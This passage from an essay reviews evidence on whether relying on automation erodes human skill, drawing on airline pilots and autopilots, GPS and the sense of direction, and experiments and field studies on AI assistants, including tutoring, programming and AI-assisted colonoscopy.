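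A small amount of practice may also help less than it appears to. Gawron describes a 1967 study of 176 military pilots by Caines and Danoff. Pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency had more deficiencies than pilots who flew as part of their duties, and those who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more did worse still. Basing a practice quota on evidence would require records of how much pilots fly by hand and how well they then perform without automation. In 2016, the FAA and most of the airlines in the audit were not even recording how much pilots flew by hand.

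Recording manual flying can discourage pilots from practising it, though. Airlines routinely analyse flight data for deviations, and a pilot flying by hand produces more of them than an autopilot does. RASG-PA advises airlines to tolerate more variation from crews who are practising, and to reassure them that they won't be punished for it.

In November 2022, the FAA issued broader guidance in Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022). It covers flying by hand, managing automation, monitoring, and controlling the aircraft's speed and height. Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying. The circular is still in force, but its recommendations, like those in the alerts, are not mandatory.

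European regulators are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), revises a 2013 bulletin. It also encourages airlines to have pilots practise flying by hand, mainly in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. It notes that the American circular allows for extensive manual flying in normal operations, but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise with passengers on board. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation, except at take-off and landing, to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain height. EASA concluded that the problem did not justify a binding directive.

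### Safer with automation, weaker without it

Regulators have good reason not to restrict automation itself. RASG-PA reports that newer generations of aircraft have lower fatal accident rates in Airbus's figures for 1958 to 2022, and it considers cockpit technology's contribution undeniable. EASA and the American auditors also credit automation with making flying safer. Engines, air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same decades, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from automation, but it would be hard to argue that pilots should go back to flying everything by hand.

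An invented example shows how automation can save lives overall while the loss of skill still costs some. Suppose that pilots flying entirely by hand have 10 serious accidents per million flights. Automation reduces this to 1 for as long as it works, but on 100 flights in every million it fails and the pilot has to take over. If pilots in good practice mishandle 1% of these takeovers and pilots out of practice mishandle 5%, the totals are:

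| | Serious accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| Flying by hand | 10 |
| Automation, pilots in practice | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Automation, pilots out of practice | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The airline is safer with automation even if it lets its pilots' skills fade, but it could prevent two-thirds of the remaining accidents by keeping its pilots in practice. An airline that only compared its record with the days before automation would see an improvement and miss the four accidents it could have avoided. The calculation leaves out the risk of practice. A pilot practising on a real flight may make a mistake that the autopilot would not have made, which is why EASA wants airlines to choose the conditions carefully. Simulator practice avoids this risk but takes pilots and equipment out of service.

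Airlines are well placed to measure how much automation erodes pilots' skills, because they already record flights and bring pilots into simulators several times a year. They could test new first officers without automation before they start work, randomly assign some of them to extra practice flying by hand, and retest everyone each year without notice. The practice should include navigation and fault-finding, which seem to fade most and which studies miss if they only measure how closely pilots follow a radio beam. If only the pilots without extra practice declined, there would be little doubt that lack of practice was the cause. The results would also help the FAA decide whether to set a quota for flying by hand.

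### From pilots to people who use AI

Airline pilots are unusual because airlines select them, they must qualify before they carry passengers, and they return to the simulator regularly. Tomas needs no licence to summarise contracts, and nobody tests whether he can do it without AI. If pilots lose skill despite these protections, people without them might well lose more from the same amount of disuse.

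Private owners of fast aircraft resemble many AI users more closely than airline crews do. King notes in *Hands on*, an article for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that airline crews may fly 700 to 900 hours a year and most of these owners far fewer, so the owners' hand-flying skills can fade quickly. The beginners Childs and colleagues tested may be closer still to many AI users, because they had only just learned the skill when they stopped using it.

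However, people who use AI may get much more practice than pilots do. Pilots hand over nearly the whole flight to automation, whereas many people use AI for some letters and write the rest themselves. Someone who drafts half their work alone may keep much of their skill, just as the short-haul pilots did with a few landings a week.

The pilots' better results on hand-eye skill offer Tomas little reassurance, because summarising a contract is nearly all cognitive work. His errors would probably resemble the 747 pilots' errors in navigation. He may remember what an indemnity clause does but fail to notice that a definition twenty pages earlier changes its meaning. Unlike a pilot, he can stop and reread, so the pilots' results probably exaggerate how badly he would do with a day to spare. They are a closer guide to work under time pressure, such as a doctor's in an emergency department.

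Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might preserve their cognitive skills by following the computer's work more actively, for example by checking its calculations against their own. Tomas could do something similar by reading each contract and noting its main risks before he opens the AI summary. It is uncertain whether this would work, even for pilots. The researchers called for a study of it and warned that people find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

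They also limited their reassuring result about hand-eye skill to pilots who had mastered the skill in the first place. Ines, who learned her job with AI from the start, never mastered the work without it. Airbus had this problem in mind when it planned the training for its A350 airliner in 2014. Pilots fly by hand in their first simulator session and start using the automation only afterwards. A firm could train new staff in the same order, having them summarise contracts alone until they reach an acceptable standard and only then giving them the AI.

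## Does satellite navigation weaken the sense of place?

Satellite navigation, usually called GPS (Global Positioning System), is a useful comparison for AI because it does cognitive work, has been common since the 2000s, and could hide the loss of a skill. Almost every adult can find their way around to some degree, but nobody tests them on it as airlines test pilots. A driver who can no longer find an unfamiliar street unaided may never notice, because they follow the phone's directions.

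People who say that GPS ruins the sense of direction may mean that drivers learn less about a route when they follow GPS instructions, that regular users are worse at finding their way without it, or that GPS made them worse. There is reasonable evidence that drivers learn less about the route, but very little that GPS has caused a lasting decline.

### Learning the route being driven

In a 2008 experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes with GPS, a paper map, or no aid. The GPS users walked further and took longer, according to *Rethinking GPS navigation*. They were also worse than the unaided walkers at pointing back to the start and drawing the route. But the unaided walkers had already followed each route once with an experimenter, and GPS devices in 2008 had small screens that few people were used to.

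*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies, including six experiments that compared what people learned about a place with and without GPS. GPS users learned less in two experiments and more in two, and the other two found no difference. Both results in favour of GPS are weak. In one experiment, the GPS users kept their devices during the test, and in the other they drew more paths on their maps but no more landmarks. In one of the experiments where GPS users learned less, by Münzer and colleagues, people following turn-by-turn directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass display, but they learned the layout less well.

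Other experiments have had similar results. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving simulation in which spoken directions made people worse at recognising scenes and slower when they tried to repeat the route, probably because people who follow instructions pay less attention to their surroundings.

GPS probably reduces what people learn about the route they are on, though the size of the effect seems to depend on the device and on what the comparison group uses instead. This hardly matters for a visitor who never returns, but it matters more for someone who follows instructions to the same hospital every week and still couldn't get there without them.

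### Two ways of finding the way

People can learn less about one route without becoming worse at learning routes in general. To test whether the general ability declines, researchers distinguish two strategies. With spatial memory, people learn where landmarks lie in relation to each other and build a mental map, which depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain. With a stimulus-response strategy, they learn a series of actions, such as turning left at the church. This depends on the caudate nucleus, which is also involved in habits such as riding a bicycle. The stimulus-response strategy works well on a familiar route but is little help when the road past the church is closed. GPS instructions resemble this strategy because they also tell the driver to turn at a certain point.

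Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, used a virtual maze to test whether people learn where things are or which way to turn. Twelve paths lead out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and a pond in the distance. The computer shows the paths in pairs, and only one path in each pair leads to an object. Suppose the object is down path 3, which is on the left when it appears with path 4. One person may learn that the object is a little to the right of the pyramids, and another may learn to go left on seeing the pyramids. Both succeed until the computer pairs path 3 with path 2, which puts path 3 on the right, and the person who learned to go left takes the wrong path.

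In a second maze with eight paths, people had to remember which paths they had visited. They then drew a map of the maze and described how they had solved it.

### Do GPS users navigate worse?

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions. About three years later, 13 of them came back for a second test. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 95% intervals in brackets. The right-hand column correlates GPS use during the period between the two tests with the change in each score.

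| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | GPS hours between tests (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First maze, first trial with new pairs | −0.22 [−0.41, −0.01] | 0.05 [−0.60, 0.60] |
| First maze, second trial with new pairs | −0.08 [−0.36, 0.15] | −0.68 [−0.91, −0.10] |
| Both trials together | −0.20 [−0.41, 0.01] | −0.15 [−0.72, 0.50] |
| Map drawn from memory | −0.22 [−0.41, −0.02] | −0.52 [−0.79, −0.21] |
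| Landmarks used | −0.21 [−0.38, −0.05] | −0.32 [−0.68, −0.05] |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 [−0.42, −0.09] | −0.57 [−0.95, 0.61] |

Among the 50 drivers, those with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps and relied less on spatial memory. But they learned both mazes about as quickly as the others, so they were not simply worse at reaching the goal. When a wall hid the landscape at the end of the second maze, heavy GPS users made errors at about the same rate as the others (r = 0.04). This goes against the theory, because hiding the landscape should have affected them less if they depended less on landmarks.

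The correlations are also weaker than the intervals suggest. Dahmani and Bohbot expected GPS to do harm and used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier for a small effect to count as significant. In the usual two-tailed test with a sample of 50, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the correlations with lifetime hours of GPS use is that large.

Larger samples have not made the answer much clearer. Topete and colleagues gave questionnaires to 249 people, 61 of whom also took an objective test in which they learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then pointed towards them and placed them on a map. People who said they depended more on GPS scored lower on the test (r = −0.34), but the correlation with how often they used turn-by-turn directions was smaller and not significant (r = −0.23). This difference matters because the dependence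 scale measures how much people feel they need GPS, and people who get lost easily do need it.

The questionnaires also suggest that counting GPS use would overstate how much people depend on it to find their way. Respondents said they used GPS less in places they knew, and most for arrival times and traffic, which a sense of direction can't provide.

The biggest test of young adults found no overall link between reliance on GPS and navigation ability. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, had about 820 Americans play Sea Hero Quest, a phone game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to several checkpoints without it. Earlier research found that scores in the game predict how well people find their way in real cities. Players who spent more hours a week on video games took shorter routes, but reliance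 on GPS was not significantly associated with route length (β = −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.03). The link with GPS differed slightly between men and women, but the paper reports this difference as significant in one place and not in another.

Yavuz and colleagues used nearly the same reliance questionnaire as Dahmani and Bohbot, so the difference in their results may come from the tests. Sea Hero Quest players see a map before they start, whereas people in the mazes work out the layout as they go. GPS use could weaken the ability to learn a place by travelling through it but leave map reading intact.

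Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, asked 108 Chinese students to find a building shown in a street view on a rotated map. Those who depended more on GPS were as fast and as accurate as the others. The only difference was that they looked at more points on the screen, and in the whole group this link was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Miola and colleagues nevertheless count the study among those with a negative result.

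When Miola and colleagues pooled the 18 studies with usable data, they found these correlations with GPS use:

| | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

A correlation of −0.18 corresponds to about 3% of the differences between people. The correlation combines surveys of people's everyday habits with experiments in which people used GPS while learning a place, so it does not show how well regular users learn without GPS. The wayfinding result does not show this either, because people used GPS during the task in eight of the nine experiments, and those eight therefore measured assisted performance.

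Miola and colleagues rated 5 of the 23 studies at high risk of bias and 11 at moderate risk. Many experiments used tests of unknown reliability, and none reported keeping participants or experimenters unaware of who was in which group.

The evidence that GPS users navigate worse in general is therefore weak. They tend to rate their own navigation ability lower, and some tests find that they build poorer mental maps. But the differences are small and vary with the test and how researchers measure GPS use.

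### Which came first

Even a reliable difference between heavy and light users would not show that GPS caused it. Suppose that GPS has no effect on anyone's ability, and that of 100 drivers, 50 are good navigators who score 70 on a test and 50 are poor navigators who score 50. If 30 of the poor navigators and 20 of the good ones use GPS heavily, heavy users average 58 and light users 62. The correlation between heavy use and score is then −0.20, about the size that Dahmani and Bohbot found.

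Dahmani and Bohbot argue that poor navigators were not using GPS to compensate, because people who rated their own sense of direction as poor did not use it more (r = 0.07, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.27). But these self-ratings were a bad guide to ability. Drivers who thought they had a good sense of direction did worse on the second trial with new pairs (r = −0.28), and no better in the second maze. A poor navigator could therefore use GPS heavily without believing they were one. Someone who takes little interest in their surroundings might also use GPS more and notice fewer landmarks.

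The 13 drivers who came back provide better evidence, because their scores can be compared with their own earlier ones. Those who had used GPS most since the first test had declined more on the second trial with new pairs, in drawing maps and in using landmarks. But among the original 50 drivers, GPS experience was linked to lower scores on the first trial and hardly at all on the second, while among the 13 it was linked to decline on the second and hardly at all on the first. With so few people, one or two unusual drivers could produce a large correlation. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned the follow-up, and most of the original group had moved away or could not be reached. They warn against strong conclusions, though elsewhere in the paper they say that any decline "can therefore be attributed" to GPS.

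A follow-up like this also cannot show whether GPS use rose before ability fell. Topete and colleagues suggest that GPS use and poor ability may reinforce each other, with unsure navigators relying on GPS, getting less practice and becoming less sure. Ishikawa tried to separate the two in 2019 by adjusting for people's self-rated sense of direction and their spatial aptitude. People who had used in-car navigation more still found their way less efficiently, but the test had only three trials.

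In the closest thing to a direct experiment, Fajnerová and colleagues had people use GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week over three months. Afterwards, those who had used it estimated directions and found their way about as well as those who had not. Miola and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias, and three months may be too short for a skill to fade.

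The lack of a correlation in the Sea Hero Quest study does not rule out harm either. Yavuz, interviewed in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024), argued that if GPS were bad for people, its heaviest users should be worse navigators. But a sales representative who visits a new town every week may use GPS constantly and also get a lot of practice finding the way from the car park, and that practice could hide a loss caused by GPS. It is plausible that GPS causes a lasting decline, but nobody has established that it does.

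### Older drivers and longer journeys

Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 drivers with an average age of 71, 82% of whom used GPS. Drivers who used it more often rated their own orientation ability lower but did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. Confidence may therefore influence GPS use more than ability does.

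Most of these drivers learned to find their way long before GPS was common, much as Tomas had a skill before he had the tool. Their results are weak evidence about people who have followed a phone since their first driving lesson. Those people are more like Ines. If GPS mainly prevents the skill from forming, the harm might not appear among older drivers for decades.

GPS also seems to help people get around. Among the drivers who did worse on a navigation test, those with GPS drove about 6,400 miles a year, compared with about 5,000 for those without it. Morrissey and colleagues also cite earlier research that found GPS made older adults more willing to travel to unfamiliar areas. In Sen's terms, someone who will now drive to a friend's new house has gained a capability, even if their unassisted performance has slipped a little. But people who drive a lot also have more reason to get GPS,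 so it would be inconsistent to treat the extra miles as an effect of GPS while dismissing the poorer maps as reverse causation.

How much a lost skill matters also depends on the place. A driver whose phone dies in a town can read signs or ask someone. Dahmani and Bohbot point to the Inuit, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars. A straight GPS route may cross dangerous ground, and a traveller who relies too heavily on GPS could die if the device fails.

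### A trial of turn-by-turn directions

Researchers could settle the question of cause by randomly assigning people to different ways of using GPS. Few drivers would agree to give it up for three years, but many might agree to look over the route on a map before setting off and turn on instructions only if they got lost. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* compared previewing the route with following turn-by-turn instructions in a field study of 195 students in Melbourne, so people can manage route preview on foot for a short time. Keeping it up for years would be harder, because anyone running late will be tempted to switch the directions on. Researchers could use phone logs to measure how much the two groups' habits differed, since logs would be more accurate than asking people to remember.

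Everyone would take the same tests without GPS at the start and then once a year. The tests should include navigating both an unfamiliar neighbourhood and a virtual maze, and the examiners should not know who is in which group. Phones could collect some of the results. In *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, published in January 2026, people pointed their phones towards where they thought north was, several times a day for two weeks, and the compass recorded how far off they were. Two weeks is too short to see a decline, but researchers could repeat the exercise every year.

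If turn-by-turn directions lowered scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, a study that tested people only at the end would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for starting scores could cut this to about 200 per group if first and last scores had a correlation of about 0.7. Only 26% of Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers came back, and a study with that return rate would have to recruit more than 1,500 people to finish with 400. Researchers would do better to plan the follow-up from the beginning and pay people to return.

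The trial should study new drivers separately, since they may fail to develop a skill that experienced drivers only have to keep. If researchers could not assign people at random, they could follow a large group with yearly tests and phone logs to see whether heavy GPS use comes before or after a drop in scores. A randomised trial would be more convincing, because people who choose to use GPS heavily may differ in other ways. If the trial's two groups still had nearly the same scores after three years, the decline among those 13 drivers in Montreal was probably due to chance or to something other than GPS.

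## Does AI use weaken later work without AI?

There is little long-term evidence about people who use AI chatbots, because most of them began after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, whereas pilots have flown with autopilots for decades. In most experiments, people use AI for a few minutes or a few lessons, then the researchers take it away and test everyone without it. People who have just lost the AI often score lower than people who never had it, but it is hard to tell why.

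Suppose Tomas summarises contracts with AI all morning, then writes a poor summary without it in the afternoon. He can't have forgotten how in four hours. He has probably got used to quick answers and is trying less hard, a short-term drop in effort that may be gone the next day. He has lost a skill (deskilling) only if he keeps scoring lower than he used to, even when he is rested and has a good reason to try. If Ines writes an equally poor summary, she may never have learned how (never-skilling). A client who needs a summary that afternoon gets a poor one in all three cases, but only deskilling takes away a fallback that somebody already had.

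Researchers could separate these explanations by testing people before they use AI, comparing them with people who keep practising without it, and testing everyone again after a break, with a reward for correct answers. Hardly any experiment does all of this.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems that gradually became harder. Just over half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, and the third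 gave 201 people reading-comprehension questions instead. Participants could skip any problem.

| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed controls who couldn't do fractions, but people in the AI group who couldn't do them could still pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. The researchers pointed out this flaw and fixed it in the second experiment by screening people with a short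 test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solve rates shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Part of the remaining gap comes from people giving up. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the fraction problems they attempted, and the controls about 83%. Participants had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers and wrong answers carried no penalty. The controls had also just done 11 problems by themselves, which was useful practice for the next three.

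How people used the AI seems to matter too. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the fraction problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the controls. The 12% who had not used the AI solved 89%. Not using the AI can't explain why they did better than the controls, who had no AI either, so they were probably keener or more able to begin with. The people who asked for answers may have been less keen, although all the groups had scored about equally on the short test beforehand.

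Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They warn that the effects could build up over years of use, and they present their results as evidence for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But each participant did only one session of about 15 minutes, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. An adult who could add fractions before the session could almost certainly still add them afterwards. The experiments are good evidence that people make less effort just after losing AI, and they may also show the effect of missed practice, but they are not evidence of deskilling.

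Even this slump doesn't always appear. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina had to diagnose a business problem in a reply to their boss, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. Straight afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and those with less education did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations).

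Cruces and colleagues paid people according to their performance, including on the questions without AI, which may explain why their participants kept trying. But those questions asked for the cause of the problem they had just worked on and for details they remembered. Someone could answer well because the AI had told them the cause, and still be unable to diagnose a new problem. Heavy users of the AI did much better on these questions only if they had put sustained effort into the task.

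*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it, with no harm or benefit detected afterwards. It also describes a study lasting several weeks in which people judged whether claims were true. Their accuracy on new claims just after using AI declined from week to week, while their accuracy at the start of each session did not improve. If their starting accuracy did not fall either, they were probably slumping temporarily after each use of AI rather than getting worse at judging claims. Such a slump still matters for fallback capability, because the first hours of an outage come right after people have been using AI.

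### Learning less from the work

In other experiments, people learn something new with AI's help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code) with or without AI. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, the 52 developers then took a quiz, and those who had used AI averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users were worse at debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts.

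Shen and Tamkin found no significant time saving on average from using AI, although developers who handed over all the coding did save some time and learned less about the library. The researchers identified six ways of using the AI, and in three of them the developers stayed mentally engaged and still learned well. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who stayed engaged may already have been better learners.

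Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared two AI tutors based on GPT-4 in a 2025 experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. One answered any question like an ordinary chatbot. The other gave hints that teachers had helped design and withheld the full answer. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that students with the unrestricted tutor did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in an exam without the tutor. Students with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam.

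If the controls had averaged 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, students with the unrestricted tutor would have scored 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and students with the hint-giving tutor 68 and 30. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would wrongly think that both groups were far ahead. Hints prevented the harm but did not help students learn more than they would have without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes this as the general pattern so far for assistants that restrict their answers. Similarly, in a writing experiment with 117 university students, those who used ChatGPT produced better essays but did not learn significantly more about the subject than students who had other kinds of help or none.

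Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, varied how much an AI revealed about a puzzle in which people used logical clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for at least 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, and then alone again. Those with the option could ask for help once per puzzle, and lost a few points each time they did. The AI was always right. One version revealed the positions of three objects, and the other revealed the position of one. After exclusions, 132 people remained.

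People with the more informative AI did somewhat better while they had it, and afterwards did about as well as people who had never had AI. People with the less informative AI gained nothing while they had it and did worse afterwards, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suspect that a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. If so, a less informative AI can be worse for learning than a more informative one.

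Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, did worst. In the last phase they took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 objects correctly, while non-users with similar starting scores took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. Light users placed slightly more objects correctly than their matched non-users (4.9 against 4.6). These comparisons are not randomised, and someone who finds the puzzles confusing will ask for more help. There were also only 24 heavy users, and the non-users matched with them did better than those matched with light users, so chance may account for some of the contrast between heavy and light use.

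*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), another experiment with logic puzzles, found that people asked for help more often when it cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was removed. How well people learned depended more on how much they reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked. Requiring people to try first may therefore protect learning better than limiting their requests. Wu and colleagues also found that weaker participants with the more informative AI were slightly more confident than stronger ones that they had found a strategy, although they did worse on the puzzles. Like Tomas, they could not judge from their assisted work how well they would do alone.

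Most participants in this puzzle study improved between the first and last phases, with the typical participant going from 1.9 correctly placed objects a minute to 3.4. So heavy users did worse because they learned less than others, and few people lost an ability they had at the start. The same is true of the developers, who did not know the library beforehand, and of the students, who were still learning the mathematics. These experiments support Ines's case of never-skilling, at least over a few hours or weeks. Researchers don't yet know whether people who learn less at first catch up later.

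People sometimes seem to learn from AI instead. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Cruces and colleagues cite the study's estimate that agents resolved 15% more issues an hour, with gains of 30% or more for the least skilled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when software outages stopped the suggestions, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from its replies.

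This result from a real workplace is evidence against the idea that people always lose ability when AI helps them. But the outages were short. The least skilled agents also had the most to learn, and the result is weak evidence about agents who were already excellent and had more skill to lose. The assistant left each agent to read the suggestion, decide whether to use it and talk to the customer. Agents would have much less to learn from an AI that resolved the whole complaint.

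### The colonoscopy dispute

The best-known study of experienced people comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres then switched the tool on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

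| Examinations without AI | Three months before AI arrived | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). These doctors had the skill before they had the AI, so if AI caused the fall, they may have lost a fallback they already had.

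The main objection is that the doctors examined different patients in the two periods. The second group's median age was three years lower, which would lower detection, but it also included more men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not adjust for every difference. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

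Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who see many more patients in the same three months may spend less time on each. They would then find fewer adenomas even if their skill had not changed.

The results of the examinations with AI also make it more likely that patients or working conditions changed. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Trials usually find that these tools raise detection, so something else may have lowered it both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favor a different explanation, which their data fit equally well: trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because regular exposure to it makes the doctors in the comparison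 group worse.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report another objection, that the other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing, because adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, like the main detection rate, and the drop just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Detection of advanced adenomas stayed stable, which is better evidence against a loss, but these growths are rare, and the study was too small to rule out a large change in either direction.

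The fall was also very uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. It fell most at the centres where it had been highest. This may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

If the fall is real, the doctors may have changed where they look without forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks might keep waiting when the AI is off. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change skill reallocation. They argue that it is safe only if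 hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

A Norwegian trial has since tested doctors after AI was completely withdrawn. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, since Norway's national registry already records this.

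| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors appeared to improve, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The researchers suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors' problem was closer to a lapse of attention than to a lost skill.

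The Norwegian trial is reassuring but not conclusive. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they were on average two years into the study, so the experience they gained could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations each in that phase. The trial also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

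A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained or improved them, and the rates of doctors who started low did not change significantly.

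*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls this result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for other reasons. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors in this study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This concern is about assisted performance, but it also means that a steady adenoma detection rate may not show whether a doctor is still good at finding the most dangerous growths.

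Of the experiments and field studies on AI, only these three measured how well experienced people performed a familiar skill without AI after months of using it. One found a decline, which may have had other causes, and the other two found no decline. AI use may plausibly weaken skills, especially given the evidence from pilots, but no study has established that it does.

### The missing study

Researchers still need to randomly assign people who are already good at a task to different ways of using AI for it, then follow them for a year or more. A law firm about to introduce AI could ask a randomly chosen half of its experienced staff to use it to summarize every contract, and the other half to keep summarizing one contract in five without it. Barring some staff from using AI at all would give a clearer comparison, but few would agree to that for a year, and some would probably use AI in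 secret.

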